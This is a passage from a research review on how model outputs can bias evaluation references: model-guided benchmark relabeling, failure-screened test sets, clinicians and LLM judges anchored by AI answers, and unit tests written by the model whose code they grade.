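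The better evidence that the corrections are sound is that the lexicographers did not know the old labels and could change one only by majority. But the task was difficult, and all three chose the same fine-grained sense on only 35.5% of the reviewed items.

### The tailwind and the replies to it

Philippov and colleagues state the problem openly. Since reviewers could change a label only where the panel disputed it, every correction moved toward a reading that at least one leading model preferred. They call this a "structural tailwind" for language models and make no attempt to subtract it. They do offer several arguments that it is not just a bias toward GPT-5.5:

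- Models from outside the panel also gained. Claude Fable 5 came out after the selection, so it cannot have influenced which items people reviewed, yet it gained 177 items and lost 17.
- GPT-5.5 was not the best model on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the benchmark. It scored 66.1% on them, compared with 68.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although these differences are too small to separate the models.
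- Five model families outside the panel unanimously disputed only 16 of the 4,554 unreviewed labels. At least four of the five disputed 51.

These arguments make it unlikely that bias toward one model explains the whole gain, but it may explain part of it. GPT-5.5, which was used to choose the items for review, also gained the most, moving from last of the three leading models on the old labels to first on the new ones. The differences are small, and the paired tests do not reliably separate the three models on the new labels.

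The arguments apply less to a bias toward language models in general. Philippov and colleagues found that the leading models agreed with one another far more than people did, and they attribute this partly to shared biases. In one example, the leading models all chose the same wrong sense of *negotiation*, matching the old label. Reviewers caught the error because the panel still disputed the item. They would not have seen an item on which all the models agreed with an incorrect old label.

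The count of 16 disputed labels also misses such mistakes, because it includes only labels that the models reject. If 2% of the unreviewed labels were wrong and GPT-5.5 agreed with all of them, its score would be 1.9 points too high. The 2% is hypothetical, because Philippov and colleagues did not have people check a random sample of the 4,554.

### Errors among the undisputed items

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did estimate how many errors remain among items that their method does not flag. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where researchers use it to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Land and Bikel modeled the chance that a model matches the key on a question as

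floor + (ceiling − floor) × S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where S rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a question with a good key, the ceiling should be near 1, because a sufficiently able model will almost always match it. If the key is wrong, stronger models may match it less often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged it if the second version explained the answers better. This draws more information from a disagreement than a simple vote, because it distinguishes questions that weak models miss from questions that strong models miss.

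The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions it could analyze. Of these, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Disagreement between strong models and the key is therefore a good guide to errors. But there were about 18,300 unflagged questions, so if these rates are right, roughly 550 of them are faulty, compared with about 700 of the flagged ones. Rechecking only the flagged questions would then miss more than two-fifths of the faulty ones.

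The rates are uncertain because no one reviewed all the questions by hand. GPT-5.4 assigned the reference verdicts after reading the judgments of several strong models. Land and Bikel acknowledge that these verdicts are not independent of the disagreement the method measures. Both the flag and the check could miss an error that strong models share with the key, so the 3% may be too low. The analysis also left out 1,685 questions on which every text-generating model gave the same answer. Most of those answers matched the key, and disagreement between models could not reveal any that were wrong. Land and Bikel treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not to change its label.

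In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) went further and rescored models on a key revised by discrepant resolution. They used four datasets of yes-or-no questions about whether a text is consistent with a source, such as a summary with its article. They sampled 160 items from each dataset and had four language models answer each item with four prompts. When the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the study's authors judged the item without seeing either answer. The original label was kept for all other items.

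Depending on the dataset, the models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, and the experts found errors in 6.2% to 21.2% of all labels. On average across the datasets, the experts sided with the models in slightly under half of the disagreements. When the models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong.

On yes/no items, every correction also gives the combined answer a point. Its agreement with the key therefore rose by exactly the rate of errors found, from about 72% to 85%. The individual models changed as follows:

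| Model | Part of the group that disputed labels? | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, revised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 73% | 83% |
| PaLM 2 | yes | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | no | 74% | 83% |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained for this task | no | 76% | 73% |

Nahum and colleagues conclude that many apparent mistakes by language models were labeling errors. The experts' blind review supports this. GPT-4o's score rose nearly as much as GPT-4's, even though GPT-4o was not used to flag labels in this part of the study. However, the two models come from the same company, so they are not very independent of each other.

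DeBERTa-v3's drop from second place to eighth among nine models, ranked by how well their scores separate the two classes, is harder to interpret. It had trained on other items from the same datasets, so it may have lost credit for repeating their labeling errors, as classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels can. But the procedure was also less favorable to it, because nobody rechecked an item if DeBERTa-v3 was right and both the key and the group of language models were wrong. The selection may therefore explain part of the drop.

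### Coding problems chosen because a model failed

An audit can also select the items a model failed without revising the answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, a solution counts as right if it passes the problem's tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem.

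They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that many correct solutions would not have, such as a particular function name that the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages apply only to problems chosen because o3 had trouble with them. They amount to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty. The engineers did not examine the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. If some of those had tests weak enough for faulty code to pass, the audit would tend to miss them. It was therefore a good way to explain why scores had stopped rising, but not to find out whether existing scores were too high.

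OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly because models had also seen some of the problems and solutions during training. It did not recalculate any scores from the audit. Deleting the 82 faulty problems could have raised the best score at the time from 80.9% to as much as 96.8%, if the model had failed all of them.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, did look for errors that help a model. It covers SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for deeper review. Human reviewers formed their own opinion of a task before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 tasks to be broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem they chose most often was tests with too little coverage, which let incomplete solutions pass.

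Correcting those tests would lower scores. An evaluator who looked only at failed attempts would probably overlook many of the weak tests, because a solution that passes a test agrees with it. Even this audit left 445 tasks without the deeper review, so its estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken depends on how well the filter worked.

### Keeping only the items that models fail

When a test becomes too easy, some benchmark makers keep only the questions on which current models are marked wrong, rather than using those disagreements to correct the answer key. They want to keep hard questions, but this also keeps questions where the model's answer is right and the key is wrong.

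In the example of 1,000 four-option questions, keeping only those where the model disagrees with the key leaves 230. The key is wrong on 95 of these, or 41%, compared with 10% of the original set. The model scores zero against this key, though it is right on 85 of the 230. This is incorporation bias in the opposite direction, because the model's outputs select the questions on which its score will be too low.

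Guo measured this effect with ImageNet's two sets of revised labels. A *failure screen* keeps an image only if one or more classifiers fail to give its original label. Guo applied hundreds of such screens to the 50,000 validation images and counted the wrong labels among those that survived:

| Screen | Images kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard classifier, ResNet-50, fails | about 25% | 28% |
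| Four models fail, the rule behind the benchmark ImageNet-D | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |

Guo summarizes the relationship as

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, c is the share of wrongly labeled images that the screen keeps, f is the share of all images that it keeps, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the kept images. The product πc is the share of the collection that is both wrongly labeled and kept, and dividing it by f gives θ. In the 1,000-question example, π is 10%, c is 95% and f is 23%, so θ is 41%, as found above.

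A screen increases the share of wrong labels whenever wrongly labeled images survive it more often than images in general (c > f). For the strictest screen, the formula implies that about 21% of the wrongly labeled images survived, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labeled ones.

Many of the remaining images are not hard in the intended sense either. Of the images that all 66 classifiers failed, 26% were correctly labeled but showed several labeled objects, so a classifier could name one of them and still be marked wrong. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object where no classifier named a class that was present.

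The effect on scores can be large. Guo tested 36 other models on the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. The models' accuracy was 22% on all of these images and 44% on the 444 for which both sets of revised labels confirmed that only the labeled class was present. The 444 images also exclude scenes with several objects, so not all of the difference comes from wrong labels.

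How far repairing an answer key corrects the scores depends on whether the repair removes wrong answers or only adds right ones. About half of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of images that an earlier model failed, come from ImageNet. Of those with a clear revised label, 32% have no correct answer among the accepted ones. Adding the missing classes to the accepted answers raises the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the wrong original answers stay in the key, so this repair cannot lower any score.

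When Guo scored only the images that contained at least one of the classes, and accepted only classes actually present, the same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3% (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.2 to 2.2 points). Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% became correct, but 13% of those previously marked correct became wrong because they named absent classes. Most of the apparent 8-point gain therefore came from fixing only the answer-key errors that had lowered the model's score, as discrepant resolution does.

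A strict screen doesn't always raise the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-A also consists of images whose labels a classifier failed to predict, but one person labeling a sample without seeing model outputs found wrong labels on 10% of the images that could be decided, about the same share as in ImageNet as a whole. Guo traced part of the difference to the answer choices. The classifier could choose among only 200 classes, and when Guo repeated the screen on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, it kept three times as many images with a similar share of wrong labels. For ImageNet-A, people also selected clear pictures of single objects after the screen, which probably removed many bad labels.

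### Dropping the items that a model disputes

An evaluator can also delete items when a model disagrees with the key. This removes some bad answers, but it also removes the model's real errors. In the 1,000-question example, deleting all 230 items where the model and the key disagree leaves 770, on which the model scores 100%. A second model with the same original accuracy and unrelated errors would score about 84.5% on those items. In practice, the second model would probably do better, because questions that one model gets wrong are often hard for others.

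Rechecking before deleting removes most of this advantage. If a perfect rechecker deleted only the 95 discordant items where the key was wrong, 905 would remain. The model would match the key on 770 of them, or 85.1%, and its true accuracy on those 905 would be 84.5%. Almost all the inflation in the first version comes from deleting the 135 items where the key was right and the model was wrong.

LexEN deleted its 56 items only after human review, but the deletions could still have raised GPT-5.5's score because its variants had disputed the label of every one. If the version in the table above also differed from the old label on all 56, it would have scored about 90.7% on the original 4,917 items instead of 91.8% on the remaining 4,861. This gain of about a point is separate from the 3.8 points it gained from changed labels. Philippov and colleagues had good reason to remove these items,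 since the lexicographers could not settle on an answer for them, but the reviewers had no chance to remove similar items that the panel had not disputed.

Some benchmark makers have instead dropped items on which two automatic checks disagreed. Land and Bikel give the example of JudgeBench, which tests models that judge other models' answers. In its knowledge section, a pattern-matching program and a language model each verified answers whose key came from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and the makers dropped the items on which the two disagreed. For the factuality section of RewardBench 2, a similar benchmark, two language models independently judged whether answers were accurate, and the makers kept only the items on which the models agreed.

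Neither procedure guaranteed an error-free key. Land and Bikel's method flagged 14% of the analyzed JudgeBench knowledge items and 10% of the RewardBench 2 factuality items as likely errors, compared with 5% of all the questions analyzed. The JudgeBench figure comes from only 14 flagged items, and these sections may have been harder to label. The flags also come from models, though from a much larger group. Still, a filter that removes only the items on which two checks disagree will keep any wrong answer they agree on.

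## Graders who read the answer before judging for themselves

Many tasks have no answer key to recheck or filter. When a physician grades a model's advice, or one language model grades another's proof, the grader's judgment of whether the answer is right serves as the reference. A grader who has read the answer may judge the case differently from one who has not. Diagnostic researchers call this review bias and try to prevent it by hiding test results from the doctors who make the final diagnosis. These graders usually record only a grade, whereas annotators who edit drafts leave a text that others can compare with the original.

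### Two orders of work

Suppose a hospital asks a model how much of a drug to give a child in each dose. The child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg per kilogram a day, split into three equal doses. The model multiplies 15 by 18 and answers 270 mg. The right answer is 90 mg, because 270 mg is the amount for the whole day.

A physician who reads this answer and checks the multiplication will find it correct and may accept the dose. A physician who works out the dose beforehand and writes down 90 mg will see that the numbers differ and look for the reason.

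*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three similar arrangements in radiology. An AI system is a second reader if the radiologist reads the images alone before consulting it, a concurrent reader if its results are visible during the reading, and a first reader if the radiologist examines only the candidates it has picked out. Only the second-reader arrangement yields an unaided judgment, and evaluators can use that judgment only if the radiologist records it before seeing the AI result.

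The general formula for agreement still applies, with the grader's verdicts in place of a key. If h is the share of right answers that the grader accepts and w is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, then

agreement = ah + (1 − a)w

Reading first inflates the score if it makes the grader accept more wrong answers.

### How an answer influences its grader

Anchoring also affects people who correct drafts, and seeing the final answer alone is enough to cause it. A grader who has seen 270 mg may only check whether that number is acceptable instead of working out their own answer.

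A worked solution adds a different risk, because every step shown can be right while the overall argument is wrong. A grader who follows the model's multiplication is unlikely to notice that a division is missing. Supporting detail may have a similar effect on people who interpret images. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, the optometrists' responses matched the reference 81% of the time without AI, 75% with an AI diagnosis, and 68% when the AI also divided the scan into labeled regions. Each figure comes from 300 responses. The drop from 81% to 75% was no longer significant after the researchers excluded three cases, but the drop from 75% to 68% was significant in the main analysis.

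The answer can also determine where a grader looks. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study that compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray examination of the veins. The study did not indicate that anyone had read the venograms without knowing the ultrasound results, so a positive ultrasound may have prompted a closer search of the venogram. People who check written answers can also search selectively. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

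Omissions are as easy to miss in grading as in correcting drafts. If a good answer should state the maximum daily dose, a physician who lists the requirements before reading the answer is more likely to notice that the dose is missing. The equivalent in radiology is an AI result that wrongly reports nothing abnormal. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of both these missed findings and false alarms. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with sham AI results that included eight false alarms and four missed findings.

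Finally, a grader may resolve doubtful cases in the answer's favor, for example by accepting a correct dose with a muddled explanation. *Recognising bias in studies of diagnostic tests part 2* (Kea, Hall and Wang, 2019) warns that the way investigators classify indeterminate results can bias measured accuracy. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of heart scans in which some results were unreadable. Counting these against the scan gave an area under the curve of 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other ways of handling them gave 0.96 to 0.99.

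Doubtful cases can be common even when experts grade. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected three judgments on each of 1,200 model responses to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. They excluded the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure. Counting all of these as right instead of wrong would have raised the average score by 14 points.

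### Radiologists who see the AI result first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) offers the most direct comparison of judging before and after seeing an answer. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists decided which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's results together with the image. The other group recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's results, and could then revise it. The AI gave a yes or no and a confidence level for each finding, without any argument.

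The reference came from 10 to 13 other radiologists who had labeled each image independently, so the researchers could tell when the AI was wrong. Study radiologists who recorded their own reading before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. For findings critical to the animal's life, the order made little difference.

The AI was more accurate than the participants, but the group that saw its results at once made only marginally better diagnoses than the other group, because its members also followed the AI's mistakes. Both groups took about the same time.

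The group that answered first rarely changed its answers when the AI disagreed. This is a drawback in a clinic, since the AI was usually more accurate, but mostly an advantage when evaluating the AI, because its errors can't have influenced the unchanged answers. The readers' own errors would still count against the AI, as errors in any independent reference do.

Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with laypeople, which gave mixed results. One found that people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first, another found marginal gains in overall performance, and a third detected no anchoring. More recently, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reported a randomized experiment in which answering first made trainee teachers less likely to follow misleading advice. Their own answer may have given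 them something to compare the advice with. It could also have committed them to that answer and made them resist good advice, but the experiment did not measure either mechanism.

Other experiments vary the AI result rather than the order of work, which shows how strongly a visible answer can influence judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

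| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't include unaided readings, so some of the gap between right and wrong suggestions may reflect the help that right suggestions gave. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included an unaided reading. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulges in the arteries, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the AI marked a bulge that did not exist, inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced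 readers. Greater experience protected readers completely in this small study but only partly in the mammogram study.

People can also be more skeptical of an AI than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed mammograms after either an AI or a human had given a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct warnings. The apparent source of an answer therefore matters, but measuring how much either source influenced the readers would have required a group that saw no first opinion.

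All these experiments involve images or short decisions, so they do not establish how much a long mathematical proof or computer program would sway an expert grading it, where reading the answer is most of the work. The finance professionals who graded responses for Krumdick and colleagues had a human-written solution beside each response and had to mark a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. Both measures limit the influence of a plausible answer, but the study did not measure how the professionals would have graded without them.

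### Language models as judges

Evaluators now often use a language model as the grader, which makes it easier to vary what the grader sees. In an early test, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023) had GPT-4 compare two weaker models' answers to 10 mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. They counted a trial as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

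| How GPT-4 worked | Failures |
|---|---|
| Read the answers and judged them | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the question first, with the answers already in view | 6 of 20 |
| Solved the question separately, then judged with its own solution as a reference | 3 of 20 |

Zheng and colleagues give an example of an elementary problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but misjudged after reading the answers. Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem before judging reduced its failures from 14 to 6, but this does not isolate the effect of solving first, because GPT-4 also reasoned more before judging. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 wrote its solution without seeing the answers. That comparison comes closer, but 20 trials on 10 questions are too few to measure the difference. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4, when told to solve first with the answers in view, often made exactly the same mistake in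 its own working, so its solution was not independent.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025), a trial with 70 clinicians, found the same problem by accident. The clinicians used a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to analyze each case independently before considering their opinion. In one arm the model received only the case, and in the other it also received the clinician's diagnoses. The researchers later compared the model's analyses of 29 cases from each arm with the clinicians' unaided diagnoses. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's analysis in 3% of cases when it had not seen them and in 48% when it had. The model may have listed some of them only to discuss them, but its analysis was still not independent.

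In a newer comparison with more questions and more judges, *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge answers from three weaker models on 21 tasks. On the 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the share of answers each judge marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Some judges did poorly even on wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% on these. A model that solves a question once might not solve it again, so not all of these failures show that the answer misled the judge.

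Lin, Wei and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. They measured the correlation between solving a question correctly and judging it correctly, controlling for whether the judged answer was right. This correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and task with ordinary step-by-step judging, but exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 when judges had their own answers as references. The judges were now using their own knowledge, including their errors. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. Weaker judges risk rejecting right answers that differ from their own wrong ones.

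Krumdick and colleagues separated these two outcomes. Five judge models had to pick the right response from each of 604 pairs, which contained one right and one wrong response. They judged without a reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a human expert. The table shows their agreement with the human experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

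| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | no | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
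| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | yes | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | no | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

All five judges did better with their own answer on questions they could solve, and none did better with it on questions they couldn't solve. Several of the differences are small compared with their margins of error. When the judges graded one response at a time, the pattern was less consistent, and two of the five did slightly worse with their own answer even on questions they could solve. The human-written answer helped every judge in both tasks.

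Solving the problem first also offers little protection if the judge and the graded model are the same. The judge then compares the model's answer with another answer from the same model, which probably contains some of the same errors. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own responses more often than other models' responses. The gap was especially large when the judges had no reference or used their own answer as one.

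A reference can sway judges, as can the answer they are grading. On questions that GPT-4o could solve, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed. It was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with references that experts had deliberately made wrong. References from other questions caused no comparable drop, so the judges were evidently responding to the misleading content. Judges still accepted some responses that conflicted with a wrong reference. Most of these verdicts were reasoning errors, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed, but in some cases the judge recognized the reference was wrong and overruled it.

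A model-written reference needs checking before a judge relies on it. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 reference answers to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. They found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines the opposite failure, in which a judge's own knowledge interferes with comparing an answer to the reference provided.

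Even a correct reference can narrow what a judge looks for. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied only the material shown to three judges on seven benchmarks. A reference answer helped on questions with a single answer. But for news summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the original article. A summary can be accurate without resembling the reference, and a judge that compares the two summaries may neglect the article.

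### Can reading an answer inform the grader?

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A person who could not factor 8,051 can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors by multiplying them. A physician who has forgotten a drug interaction may recognize it when the model names it, and then look it up. In such cases, seeing the answer improves the grader's judgment, and a grader forced to solve the problem first would reject many right answers.

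A grader who learns from answers and one who defers to them can produce the same score. Suppose a grader working alone accepts 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If reading the answers first makes the grader accept half of the answers he or she would otherwise have rejected, right or wrong, the rates rise to 80% and 52.5%. A grader who learns from the answers might instead accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

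| Grader | Score of a model that is right 80% of the time | Score of a model that is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Solves first | 49.0% | 32.5% |
| Reads first and gives in | 74.5% | 66.3% |
| Reads first and learns | 74.0% | 50.0% |

For the better model, the last two graders' scores are half a point apart, and both are closer to the truth than the score from the grader who solves first. Their scores for the weaker model differ much more. The measured gap between the two models is h − w times the true gap of 30 points. Learning from the answer increases h − w, while merely giving in to it reduces h − w, so the measured gap is 24 points for the grader who learns and about 8 for the one who gives in.

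Only wrong answers reveal w, so an experiment that shows graders only correct answers cannot measure it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* has this limitation because all its diagnostic advice was correct. Physicians who were not experts in the task benefited considerably when the advice came with marks on the X-ray, but they may have either learned to see the abnormality or copied the diagnosis.

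In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion at the start scored 85% and those who gave their own diagnosis first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw it at the start did significantly better, by 8.9 points. This seems to support reading first, but the AI alone scored close to 90%, so deferring to it would have raised scores even if the clinicians had learned nothing. After seeing the AI's opinion, clinicians who had answered first improved their score for these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. A less accurate AI would probably have led to a worse ratio of improvements to declines.

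Graders who change their minds after seeing another judgment may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have been talked out of a sound judgment. When graders disagreed with GPT-4 about which of two responses was better, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment. The graders found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better, but the reference in this comparison was human preference, so the figures don't show whether the changes were improvements.

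Where researchers included wrong answers, the evidence mostly points to deference. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists agreed more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Krumdick and colleagues' judges read full responses to questions they could not answer themselves, which is the situation the objection describes. Grading one response at a time without a reference, they reached a kappa of only 0.03 to 0.18, so reading the responses did very little to help them identify the correct ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did better, with kappas of 0.30 and 0.39, when they could compare a right response with a wrong one. These are older models, and stronger ones may be better at checking solutions they could not have found.

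Showing people contrasting answers may also help. In the other experiment in *Confirmation bias*, showing arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. The study also reanalyzed earlier data that had been more favorable to simple ways of checking AI answers. It concluded that the human graders had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not.

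A stricter experiment would record each grader's judgment before showing an answer, then randomly assign right or plausibly wrong answers. Graders who learn from the answers should correct their mistakes after seeing right ones and keep their correct judgments after seeing wrong ones. Researchers could also ask graders to solve a similar problem afterward without seeing an answer. A physician who understood the error in the 270 mg answer should remember to divide the daily amount for the next child, while one who merely accepted a correction may repeat the mistake.

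## Tests written by the model whose code they grade

Someone has to decide what a program's right result is before a computer can run the program and check it. That automatic check makes programs seem easier to grade than medical advice. When a model writes both a program and its tests, it supplies the reference answers for its own code.

### Where the expected value comes from

A *unit test* is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an *expected value*, which is the reference answer. Programmers call the comparison an assertion.

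Suppose the hospital asks a model for a function that calculates a single dose from a child's weight, the daily amount per kilogram and the number of doses a day. The function should multiply the weight by the amount and divide by the number of doses, but the model leaves out the division. For the 18 kg child in the earlier example, who needs 15 mg per kilogram a day, the function returns 270 mg instead of 90 mg. A test that expects 90 fails and exposes the fault. But the model could end up writing 270 in the test in three ways:

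- It reads the function, sees a multiplication and works out 15 × 18.
- It runs the function and copies the result into the test.
- It misreads the task, taking 15 mg per kilogram as the amount for each dose, and makes the same mistake in the function and the test.

Recording a working program's output as the expected values in a test is a legitimate way to detect later changes in its behavior, but it can't show that the behavior was right to begin with. Hiding the code from the model when it writes the tests prevents it from reading the code or recording its output, but the model can still misread the task the same way it did when writing the code.

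A test can also miss the fault even when its expected value is correct. If the child took the drug once a day, the right dose would be 270 mg, which the faulty function would return, so a test with that input would pass without revealing the missing division.

Tests that never trigger a fault and tests with wrong expected values both raise the model's score, but only those with wrong expected values also fail correct programs. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 800 of them correct, and a set of tests for each. All 800 correct programs pass. Of the 200 faulty ones, the tests catch 80, miss 90 because no input triggers the fault, and miss 30 because the expected value matches the faulty result. The model scores 92%. If engineers then repair all 200 faulty programs, the 30 whose tests have wrong expected values will fail, so the score will be only 97% even though every program is correct.

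### A Java method and a misguided test

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives a real example involving a Java method called StringUtils.equals, which should report whether two pieces of text have the same content. Java can store text in several types of object, including String and StringBuilder, and the method should ignore the type. The faulty version used a built-in comparison that returns true only if both objects are Strings, so it returned false for a String and a StringBuilder that both contained "abc". A model that saw this code wrote a test that expected false.

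That is a *misguided test*, one that passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code. To find such tests, Zhao and colleagues ran every test on both versions of a method. They took 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in 17 open-source Java projects, and used 11 models. Two of the models worked both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 13 configurations. The averages for tests that the models wrote after seeing the faulty code are as follows:

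| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the fixed code | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | passes | passes | about 58% |
| Misguided | passes | fails | 3.84% |
| Bug-finding | fails | passes | 2.98% |
| Wrong about both versions | fails | fails | 16.36% |

Most of the remaining tests presumably did not compile. When the models were given the fixed code instead, 0.46% of their tests were misguided and 8.51% found the bug.

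The gap in bug-finding tests between faulty and fixed code overstates the harm the faulty code does, because the fixed code shows the models the correct behavior. A better baseline is the condition in which the models saw neither version, only the method's name, its inputs and the surrounding class. In that condition, 1.62% of the tests were misguided and 2.52% found the bug. Seeing the faulty code more than doubled the share of misguided tests but did not lower the share that found the bug. The bug-finding tests were concentrated in fewer methods, however, with the models finding the bug in an average of 45 of the 318 methods when they saw the faulty code and 55 when they saw neither version.

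The percentages look small partly because the models wrote about 11 tests per method. On average, 62 of the 318 methods, or about 20%, received at least one misguided test when the models were given the faulty code. When they were not given it, 29 methods still received one. The models cannot have taken the expected values in those tests from the method itself. The surrounding code may have suggested them, or the models may have made the same wrong assumption as the programmer.

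When given faulty code, models with extended reasoning wrote a larger share of misguided tests than models without it (4.61% compared with 2.94%). Configurations that produced a larger share of bug-finding tests from fixed code also tended to produce a larger share of misguided tests from faulty code (correlation 0.72). A model that follows code closely seems to write better tests from correct code but worse ones from faulty code.

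Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect by giving three open models either the faulty or the fixed code and measuring the probability each assigned to existing tests. With DeepSeek-V3, the misguided tests had an average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) of −1.21 after the faulty code and −1.31 after the fixed code. On average, each token was about 10% more probable after the faulty code. The bug-finding tests were more probable after the fixed code. Each model scored only tests by other companies' models, so a bias toward its own style cannot explain the result.

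### Why passing on faulty code is a poor measure

About 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed code, so they did not reveal the fault. Only about 6% had a wrong expected value and failed on the fixed code. Most faults that a model's tests miss are therefore probably missed because no test triggers them.

Zhao and colleagues criticize an earlier study, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for the same reason. That study estimated how far incorrect code misleads models by counting all the tests that pass on it. The count would include the test of a once-a-day dose, although that test's expected value is right and a careful tester who had never seen the function might have written it.

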